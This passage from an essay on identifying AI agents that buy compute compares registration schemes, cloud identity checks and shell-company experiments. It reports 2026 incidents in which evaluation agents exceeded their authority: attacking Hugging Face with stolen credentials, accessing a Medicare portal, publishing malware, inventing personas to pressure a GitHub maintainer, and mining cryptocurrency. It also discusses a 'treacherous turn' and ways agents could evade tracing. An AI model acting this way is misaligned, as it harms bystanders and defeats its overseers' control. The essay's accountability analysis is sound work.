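He argued that such entities would do best in crime and terrorism, because nobody could imprison their controllers. A program can collect a ransom in bitcoin without a company, but it can't easily lease property, open a bank account or sue anyone. A company would give it an identity that other businesses accept. The company would be real, so nobody could expose it as fake, as they could an invented person.

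Bayern had argued that software could already do all this with one willing human partner. LoPucki replied that a human partner might refuse to go along with violence, could be threatened with prison and can't be copied, while an algorithm could run a company in each of several countries. In his example, an algorithm has copied itself into ten countries that each have a 90 percent chance of banning such companies, so on average one copy would survive. If the countries decide independently, the chance that at least one survives is about 65 percent. He also thought governments would be reluctant to act, since many earn fees from registering companies and a company can move to wherever the rules are weakest.

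A properly owned A-corp differs from LoPucki's entities because a human owner can close it down. If the owner is a front, the difference is mostly formal. Arbel and colleagues answer his point about relocation by proposing to enforce the rules where A-corps do business. An A-corp from a country with weak rules would still need compute and access to American customers, so providers and American businesses could insist on proper registration. This reply is convincing for an A-corp that wants ordinary American customers, but weaker for a criminal one that can rent servers from a provider elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues also concede that international coordination would be slow.

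An agent in the United States might also avoid the A-corp register by using an ordinary company. LoPucki complained in 2018 that a bill requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners had been stuck in Congress for nine years. Congress later passed such a law, but Arbel and colleagues note that companies created in the United States are currently exempt from reporting. A-corps would therefore face stricter disclosure rules than most human-run competitors. The duty to use an A-corp would have to cover agents that act through ordinary companies, and providers would have to recognise those agents.

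### Agents that wait and agents that grow rich

Some AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp would let such an AI gather money lawfully in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues reply that the AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can more easily see and seize money held in an A-corp. They also think that an AI with a lawful way to pursue its goals has less to gain from going rogue, and that other A-corps would help defend a legal system they profit from.

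The point about visible money is fair, but a court needs a reason to confiscate it, and an AI preparing a treacherous turn would give it none until it was too late. Arbel and colleagues accept that A-corps can't solve the whole problem of AI safety.

A slower danger is that A-corps come to own so much of the economy that people lose control over their own future. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could exclude them from critical sectors or let them grow only after they had built a record of trustworthiness. These measures depend on people keeping their political power. LoPucki pointed out that American companies have the right to spend money on political campaigns, so rich A-corps might have some influence over how voters and legislators treat them.

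### Registering the agent as an object

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes registering agents without making them into companies. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) treats an AI agent as a legal object anchored to one or more identified legal persons. A legal person can be a company, so the testing firm could register the agent under its own name.

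Each registered agent would have digital legal documents attached, and software would check the agent's actions against them while it ran. If the documents allowed the agent to buy one server, the system should block an order for forty before the firm owed anything. The documents could also incorporate the legislation and court decisions in force when the agent acted. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent had access to a system, but can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person's authority was valid.

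They want organisations to admit only registered agents, much as Arbel and colleagues want businesses to insist on A-corps. The AULA version may be more useful to a provider with an unpaid bill, because the registered party is the testing firm and not a separate company with $500. But AULA doesn't penalise the agent itself. If the firm closed and the agent kept running, someone would have to revoke the agent's registration.

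Blycha and colleagues also think that people who deploy agents would need this kind of infrastructure to manage and insure against strict liability. Registration and a record of each action might help an insurer set a price.

Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation of the design and a formal threat analysis among the open questions. They also list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and these would include providers that serve unregistered agents. They warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to data centres. If that happens, refusing to rent servers will be less effective under either proposal.

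### What legislatures have done

The closest American precedents are in Wyoming and Tennessee, which let "decentralised autonomous organisations" register as legal entities. These organisations make decisions through software, usually on a blockchain. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would be only a modest step further, because both rely on secure software in place of human managers. They would leave out the blockchain because it typically keeps people anonymous, and an A-corp depends on its owner being known.

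In a non-binding resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament called for an EU register of certain advanced robots and suggested that the most sophisticated might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The EU's later AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, but its entries would describe products, so a cloud provider couldn't use it to look up the particular agent requesting a server.

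Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. An A-corp might still be lawful there, because the company would be the legal person and the AI would only run it. Opponents could argue that an AI that fully controls a company's money, contracts and lawsuits has most of what personhood would give it.

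## Agents that acted without permission in 2026, and how long it took to trace them

Each agent in the 2026 incidents had a large organisation behind it that could answer for what it did, although nobody had registered the agents or given them a company of their own. The incidents are therefore a fair test of how quickly people can find an accountable party when there is one. It took at most three days in one case and almost three months or longer in another.

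### The customer that attacked Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which was testing their hacking skills in an internal evaluation called ExploitGym. They were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody at OpenAI had meant them to attack another company.

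Hugging Face quickly attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. By then it had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model had powered the agents or whose agents they were.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, it did so as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI was using its real name, but neither company knew yet that OpenAI was responsible for the attack.

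On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run. At first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its own investigation also found the stranger's account and the name of an OpenAI server, though it is unclear when Hugging Face found the server name or whether it recognised it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

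OpenAI knew weeks before the attack that its agents were misbehaving. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders traced suspicious internal activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that an intruder had administrator access to an internal system, and they revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed two days later.

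OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. On 27 June the staff already knew whose agents they were dealing with but misjudged how much the behaviour mattered, so better identification would not have helped them.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the earlier warnings or the tracing.

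### Accounts in other people's names

The agents also used accounts belonging to people unconnected to the evaluation. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts on four services. The agents relayed traffic and prepared their attacks through one, stored data in another, and only read information from the other two. An investigator who asked any of these services for the account holder's name would have received a bystander's name.

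One agent also ran code in a container, an isolated part of a server, that belonged to an uninvolved customer of the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Checking the customer's passport and bank account would presumably have turned up no problems, and would have identified that customer rather than the party responsible for the agent.

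### Incidents found in old records

The attack on Hugging Face was conspicuous enough for the company to notice, but the Australian government seems to have learned of an earlier incident only because OpenAI wrote to it.

OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. Early on 19 June, Australian eastern time, the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. OpenAI built the model, ran the agent and gave it the task, so responsibility did not have to be divided between a developer, an operator and a user.

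Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, to say that an OpenAI model was responsible.

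The email, which named the responsible company, went to an address that received security tips from the public as well as hoaxes. Staff found it at 2.12 p.m. the next day, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security flaw. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

Press reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, put the delay between the access and OpenAI's email to the agency at 84 days. That figure counts from the American date of the access, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days when both dates are taken from the same country's calendar. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it.

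The 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew whose agent it was. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable when a review covers billions of runs. OpenAI also publishes cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", which Tom's Hardware says is slow for security reasons. Publishing a flaw before the owner has fixed it could help attackers, but this risk doesn't justify waiting to tell the owner.

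Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found its incidents in a similar way but reported them faster. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 evaluation runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review began on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

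The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published. Without Anthropic's review, these victims would have had no reason to look for an accountable party.

It is less clear than in the other cases whether the agents exceeded their authority. Anthropic had told them to break into machines in a simulation and that they had no internet access, and had set no limits on where they could look. They did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the evaluation environment. One model recognised that its target was real and carried on, while another stopped. The owners of the real systems hadn't given permission in either case.

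### The agent that needed a phone number

In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model Mythos 5 tried to get money to buy a phone number. It was trying to open an account with PyPI, a public registry of software written in Python. PyPI required an email address, and getting an email address required a phone number. The model couldn't find a free number, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. It then found a free email provider that would accept it, opened the PyPI account and published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems.

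The request for a phone number worked as a light identity check and stopped the agent at first, but the agent needed only one email provider that didn't require a number. If it had controlled a wallet with a few dollars in it, it might have bought a number and passed the check. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the software after about an hour, when it had already done some harm. They could do this by examining the software, without knowing who had uploaded it.

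### False identities at the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

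In this case Anthropic and OpenAI had built the models, but AISI was the operator. It had set the task, allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI treated the incident as its own responsibility and didn't blame the developers.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It would have seemed to the maintainer that several strangers were arguing for the code, but they were all one agent working for a government institute.

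An agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Several agents could therefore share one account, and the same agent could also appear under different names. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib describe this counting problem, which GitHub could not have solved by checking a single name for each account.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, so tracing them took at most three days. Tor would have made the agent difficult for an outsider to trace, but the traffic stood out to AISI's own staff. They ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then informed GitHub and contacted other affected parties. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*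 dates the public disclosure to 4 August.

### ROME and the chips it already had

A slightly older case is more closely related to cloud computing. While researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, were training an agent called ROME, it used some of the chips assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency. It already had the chips, so it didn't need to open an account or buy anything.

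Alibaba's cloud service flagged suspicious traffic from servers where researchers were training an agent called ROME. The provider knew which customer to alert, but the researchers at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. They found the cause by comparing the times of the alerts with their training records, which showed that the agent had been active at those moments. Their paper gives no dates for these events, so it is impossible to calculate how long the tracing took.

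### The delays compared

The other four cases have dates. The Medicare dates are in Australian time, and the Anthropic figures are ranges because the company didn't say when in April the earliest incidents happened.

| Incident | Attack or access began | Organisation recognised its agents | Victim notified | Days to recognise | Days to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 | 9 |
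| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At most 54 | 83 |
| Anthropic's earliest incidents | April | 24 July | 27 July | 85 to 114 | 88 to 117 |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | At most 3 | At most 10 |

Identifying the agents was usually quick once somebody looked. Anthropic took a day, and OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face a day after its alert. Most of the delay came before anyone looked or, in the Medicare case, after OpenAI already knew.

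The table is also limited to incidents that somebody found and made public, so an organisation that keeps poor records, or chooses not to search them, would not appear in it.

### A verified customer whose agents exceed their authority

The closest real case to the testing firm's forty servers happened in OpenAI's own cloud account. In activity related to the Hugging Face incident, agents obtained OpenAI's credentials and used them to create load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across several servers, in its public cloud environment. OpenAI says these load balancers may have exposed a small part of its internal systems to the internet.

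The cloud provider would presumably have seen valid requests from one of its best-known customers. Even if it had collected everything in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, OpenAI's name, address and means of payment would all have been correct, and the agents could still have created the load balancers. OpenAI knew what it had authorised, but it had to notice for itself that the agents had done something else. On 20 July it added controls to prevent the creation of internet-facing load balancers.

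Having a real company behind the agents did help afterwards. OpenAI could stop the evaluations, remove the accounts its agents had created and shut down the models involved, none of which Hugging Face could have done. Anyone harmed could also seek damages from OpenAI, though whether it would have to pay depends on liability law.

The agents' apparent identity also varied by company. OpenAI's cloud provider saw them as OpenAI, Hugging Face saw them as the users whose credentials they had taken, and Modal saw them as another customer's software. The same group of agents exceeded their authority and used stolen credentials within a few days, although these are separate situations in theory.

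### Tests, good logs and no purchase of compute

Most of these incidents happened in tests or training runs, often with the usual safeguards switched off. AISI wrote in August that there was "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". The Medicare case is a partial exception because the agent had an everyday research task and nobody had asked it to hack anything, though this was also an internal evaluation and the model lacked the usual public safeguards.

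The organisations were also unusually well equipped to find their agents, with detailed records of what the agents did, security staff, and in some cases AI tools for reading the records. The testing firm might have only a cloud bill and whatever records the subscription seller had kept, so nine days would be a good result for a firm like that.

None of these incidents is known to involve an agent with no principal buying compute in the ordinary way. Mythos 5 failed to buy even a phone number, ROME used chips it already had, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's accounts. Conway's automatons are supposed to buy their own servers, but a person sets up each of the first ones.

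Hugging Face's position on 16 July is probably the best guide to such a case. It had a detailed log and knew that the attacker was an AI system, but did not know whose it was. It found out because OpenAI held matching records and came forward with them. If the agents had been working for nobody, Hugging Face would have had to follow the borrowed accounts one at a time, and each would have led to another victim.

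## Testing each scheme against sanctioned and unsanctioned agents

OpenAI volunteered the records that solved the Hugging Face case, but a seller of servers can't count on such help. The seller has to stop an unsanctioned agent when it places an order, or keep enough information for someone to trace the order later. The table shows which of these each scheme would achieve if used alone. "Stop" means the seller would refuse the order. "Trace" means an investigator could follow the order to a person or company that might be accountable for it.

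The comparison favors the schemes by assuming that the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal is in force and covers the customer. It also assumes that a platform vouching for a user knows who that user is, and that sellers using the last two schemes refuse agents without credentials or registration.

| Situation | Cloud KYC | Platform attestation | Wallet payment | Delegation credentials | Registration |
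|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent within its authority | Trace | Trace | Sometimes trace | Trace | Trace |
| Agent exceeding its authority | Trace | Stop above the spending cap; otherwise trace | Sometimes trace | Stop outside the written limits; otherwise trace | Stop outside the key's limits; otherwise trace |
| Stolen credentials | Neither | Neither | Neither | Stop a thief without the key; otherwise neither | Stop a thief without the key; otherwise neither |
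| Human front | Trace to the front | Trace to the front | Sometimes trace to the front | Trace to the front | Trace to the front |
| No present principal | Stop a new account; trace an old one to the former customer | Trace to the last user | Neither, once the agent lives on its earnings | Stop once the credential expires | Stop once the registration lapses; otherwise trace to the recorded owner |

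None of the schemes stops an agent that acts within its authority, which is the right result. But a slow identity check could delay such an agent too long. If the testing firm needs a server tonight and the check takes until tomorrow, its agent won't get one in time.

An agent that exceeds its authority can be refused only if its order breaks a set limit. An order for forty servers might break one, but an order for a single server to be used for the wrong purpose would not.

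Under the last two schemes, a stolen credential is useless without its secret key, but a thief who has the key leaves records in the victim's name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would make the victim's A-corp pay, which protects the seller's income but doesn't help anyone find the thief.

Tracing an order to a front is less useful than the table suggests, because the front may know almost nothing about who hired him. With wallet payment there may be no front, since an agent with money doesn't need one. The "sometimes" entries depend on whether the person behind the agent bought the crypto from an exchange that has his name.

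Only the delegation credential deals with an absent principal automatically, because it expires. Under the other schemes, someone has to notice that the firm has closed and then shut the account, remove the link to Stripe or strike the A-corp off the register. A seller could get most of the benefits of two schemes by verifying the firm once and then asking for a credential with each order, though stolen keys and fronts would remain a problem.

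### How often sellers of companies asked for identification

All of this depends on sellers carrying out the checks. The best evidence on whether businesses do so comes from experiments with shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. FATF's rules require that the authorities be able to find a shell company's real owner. In practice, the firms that sell shell companies, which are run by people and called company-formation agents, have to ask their customers for identification.

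For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman invented 21 consultants and, posing as them, sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 formation firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what a company would cost and, in nearly all versions of the email, which identity documents he would need.

The researchers randomly varied the consultant's background. In the low-risk version, he came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. In one risky version, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government procurement. In another, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

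A reply fully complied with the rules if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID, and partly complied if the firm asked for weaker evidence. Firms did not fully comply in 48 percent of replies, and in 22 percent they asked for no identification. One firm told a consultant with the terrorism profile that it could form his company anonymously for an extra $25.

Because many firms never replied, the researchers also calculated how many a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer that didn't require identification. The average was about 12 in the international sample and 11 in the American one. American firms seldom replied, but 41.5 percent of those that did asked for no documents. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified documents.

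The firms in tax havens were stricter. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that a customer would have had to approach more than 25 of them, compared with about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. By 2010, many tax havens had tightened their laws under foreign pressure.

Telling firms about the identification rule made them no more likely to follow it, even when the email mentioned penalties. When the email offered extra money for confidentiality, the share of international firms's replies requesting certified documents fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent of emails sent. Offers to set up an anonymous company without any identification also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent, as more firms refused or didn't answer.

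The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 approaches. Offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of all approaches, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Findley and colleagues treat the comparison cautiously because the two lists of firms differed, but it is hard to see any improvement from a decade of stricter rules.

### Banks that checked everyone much the same

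Banks might do better because they have larger compliance departments and face larger fines. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), a report by a consortium of investigative journalists, says the researchers tested this by forming 12 real companies and asking 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms for corporate accounts. The companies' home countries suggested different risks, including corruption in Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh and terrorist financing in Pakistan. Their stated revenue was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

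Under the international rules, banks should examine risky customers more closely. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that banks barely distinguished, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies in how often they offered accounts or properly identified the owners. The size of the customer's business made no difference either. When banks did react to an obvious risk of terrorist financing, they tended to turn the company away rather than check it more carefully. The abstract in their *Replication Data for* the published study is slightly more favourable, describing banks as "moderately responsive to risk", but it adds that the effects were small.

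The researchers suggest that large organisations follow routines, which leave little room for judging each customer. Routines can also lead them to check the wrong person. About a third of the replies that asked for identification didn't require the real owner's, so a representative's passport might have been enough. A cloud provider with the same routine could accept the freelancer's passport and learn nothing about the firm, or accept a front's passport and learn nothing about whoever hired him.

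### What carries over to cloud providers

Cloud providers differ from formation firms in ways that should help. Their sign-up software would require the same documents from every applicant, with no exceptions for customers who seem nice. A provider also has a continuing relationship with its customer and can switch off the server, whereas a formation firm may sell a company and never hear from the buyer again. Providers that bill in arrears have a commercial reason to identify their customers, though those that take payment in advance from a wallet don't.

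The experiments may also understate the problem because they measured only which documents sellers asked for. Even if compliance had been high, sellers might not have recognised a forgery.

The clearest lesson is that enforcement matters. Zimmerman concludes in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit the formation firms. In several countries that regulated them, the firms had nearly perfect records. Laws alone explain less. Findley and colleagues found that the strictness of countries' laws in 2010 accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in their formation firms' behaviour, though they call this a relatively strong relationship. A rule for cloud providers would probably need inspectors who pose as customers.

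A register of agents would need inspection too. The British company register required owners to declare themselves but, as of the 2022 paper, didn't require proof. One entry was for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". With a register like that, a cloud provider could verify an A-corp's signature and still not know who owned the A-corp.

An agent can also shop around more easily than a person, who might give up after a few applications. Suppose one cloud provider in ten skips its identity check, a rate borrowed from the formation firms because nobody has measured it for cloud providers. If the providers' practices are independent of one another, an agent that applies to twenty has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that doesn't check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models were getting better at the tasks they would need to perform to copy themselves, such as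 obtaining compute, though only in controlled, simplified environments.

### Looking for 100 accounts among a million

Even a provider that checks everyone could wrongly flag far more accounts than it correctly catches. In an invented example, agents have opened 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are unsanctioned. A check that catches 90 percent of the unsanctioned accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag 90 unsanctioned accounts and 9,999 sanctioned ones.

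The check finds 90 of the 100 unsanctioned accounts. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 sanctioned accounts, which is 9,999. Of the 10,089 flagged accounts, then, 90, or 0.9 percent, are unsanctioned. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would shut out about 111 legitimate customers for each unsanctioned agent it stopped.

It could have people review the flags instead. The Commerce Department estimates that checking one account costs $39, so the reviews would cost about $393,000, or nearly $4,400 for every unsanctioned account found. That might be worth paying if one of the agents was about to attack a hospital, but not if most were running forgotten software tests.

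Checking fewer accounts makes the flags more reliable. Suppose the provider checks only its 10,000 largest buyers, and 50 of the 100 unsanctioned accounts are among them. It catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 100 of the other 9,950. About 31 percent of its flags are now correct, and reviewing them would cost around $5,700. But it misses 55 unsanctioned accounts, 5 because they passed the check and 50 because they were too small to be checked.

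This may be a worthwhile tradeoff if the provider is looking for someone training a dangerous model, but not if it is looking for an agent that keeps itself running on one cheap server.

The provider could also run a second check on the 10,089 accounts flagged in the first version of the example. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, 81 unsanctioned accounts and about 100 others would stay flagged, so 45 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because a legitimate agent that rents forty servers at 3 a.m. is likely to look suspicious to both checks.

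### Costs for honest buyers and small sellers

Nearly everyone subject to these checks has done nothing wrong. If the provider in the invented example collected passports from all its customers, it would hold documents for 999,900 legitimate accounts to find 90 unsanctioned ones. A leak would harm those customers and could also weaken the checks, because a thief could use the stolen documents to open accounts elsewhere.

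Some legitimate applicants don't have the documents. A refugee who writes software may have no valid passport, and a student may have no bank card. If one in 200 couldn't produce an acceptable document, the provider in the example would turn away about 5,000 of them. Some would ask a friend to open an account for them. The provider couldn't tell an honest friend from a hired front, so strict checks could make real fronts harder to notice.

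Risk-based checks can also burden people because of where they come from. In the first shell-company experiment, international firms didn't reply to 44.9 percent of emails from the low-risk consultants and 58.1 percent of emails from the consultants with the terrorism profile. That profile combined nationality with work for a Muslim charity, so the experiment can't show which one mattered more. An honest consultant who fitted the profile would still have had more trouble getting an answer.

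Automating the checks would reduce delays but introduce new errors. Guda and colleagues report that their KYC agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, while manual processing had taken several days. But the agents were using an outdated policy, so they required extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. An internal audit found the mistake, but a small cloud provider might not have an audit team.

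Small providers would also have fewer customers to spread the cost over. Suppose writing and running an identification programme costs $100,000 a year. A provider with 1,000 accounts would pay $100 per account, while one with a million would pay 10 cents. Some small providers might stop serving agents or sell to larger competitors. Others might see a market for compute sold without identity checks, as Conway apparently did.

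If buyers moved to a lax seller, investigators would have fewer records to work from. A strict provider might have logged the testing firm's name and noticed unusual behaviour, but a seller that takes crypto without asking who the buyer is can offer an investigator very little. Legitimate buyers might also move to avoid the paperwork, and their ordinary traffic would make the unsanctioned agents there harder to detect.

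### Tiered checks and deposits

Tiered checks would spare most small buyers from having to supply documents. A provider might accept an email address and advance payment for a $20 order, require a signed-in user with a verified card for up to $100 a month, and ask for company documents above that. Someone without a passport could still rent a server for a night. If only the 10,000 largest buyers in the hypothetical example had to supply documents, the other 990,000 could keep theirs private.

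The bank experiment is a reason to base the tiers on something simple, such as monthly spending. Banks struggled to adjust their checks to a customer's overall risk, but software can routinely apply a spending limit. An agent can stay in the lowest tier, however, by splitting its orders. For example, it could buy $2,000 of compute by placing a $20 order on each of a hundred accounts. A provider can add up accounts that share a card or a funding source, but it can't see what the agent buys from other providers.

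Deposits would make splitting more expensive without requiring anyone's name. If every account needed a refundable $200 deposit, the testing firm would tie up $200 for its one account, while an agent with a hundred accounts would tie up $20,000. That is a lot for an agent like the one that reportedly earned about $200 in a week from blog posts. The deposit could be the same whether the buyer paid by card or from a wallet.

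However, a $200 deposit is a poor substitute for an accountable customer. It would cover less than 1 percent of the online shop's $30,000 loss. It wouldn't stop an agent that uses a stolen token, because the account's real owner would already have paid the deposit. It would also keep out some of the people that lighter identity checks were supposed to help, since a student with no bank card may not be able to afford it.

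The provider would also need fair rules for keeping deposits. If it kept the deposit of every flagged account in the first version of the invented example, it would take about $2 million from 9,999 legitimate customers. It would therefore have to investigate each flag before keeping a deposit, which brings back the cost of review.

### Refusing agents and sharing revocation lists

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want businesses to refuse significant transactions with agents that lack credentials. This closes a gap left by the other remedies, because a credential is of little use if an agent can get the same server without one. It would also give honest firms a reason to set spending limits, since they would have to put some in writing before a business would serve them.

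But the seller must first recognise that the applicant is an agent, and strict refusal would encourage more people to disguise their agents by sharing passwords with them. A seller could avoid this by asking every buyer, human or not, for a credential, but people without documents would then have the same trouble as before. Refusal also works only if most sellers take part. Nearly half of the formation firms' replies fell short of an international rule, so a voluntary agreement among cloud providers might not hold for long.

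If providers shared a revocation list, a stolen key discovered by one could be refused by the others. Suppose a thief takes the testing firm's key and rents servers from five providers. If the firm had to contact each provider separately, it might forget one, or not know that the thief had used it. With a shared list, the firm would cancel the key once, and each provider would refuse it after next updating its copy of the list.

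The list can safely include a key that its owner has cancelled, because the owner wants everyone to refuse it. Including an account that one provider merely suspects is riskier. If the provider in the invented example shared all 10,089 of its flags, 9,999 legitimate customers could lose access everywhere because of one company's mistake. The list would need a quick way to appeal, and entries based on suspicion should probably expire within days unless someone confirms them.

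Listing keys instead of names would protect privacy better, but an agent could create a new key in a moment. A list of keys would therefore work best where a verified principal must approve each new key. Listing the names of confirmed fronts would make each one harder to use again, so an agent that depended on them would have to keep finding and paying new people.
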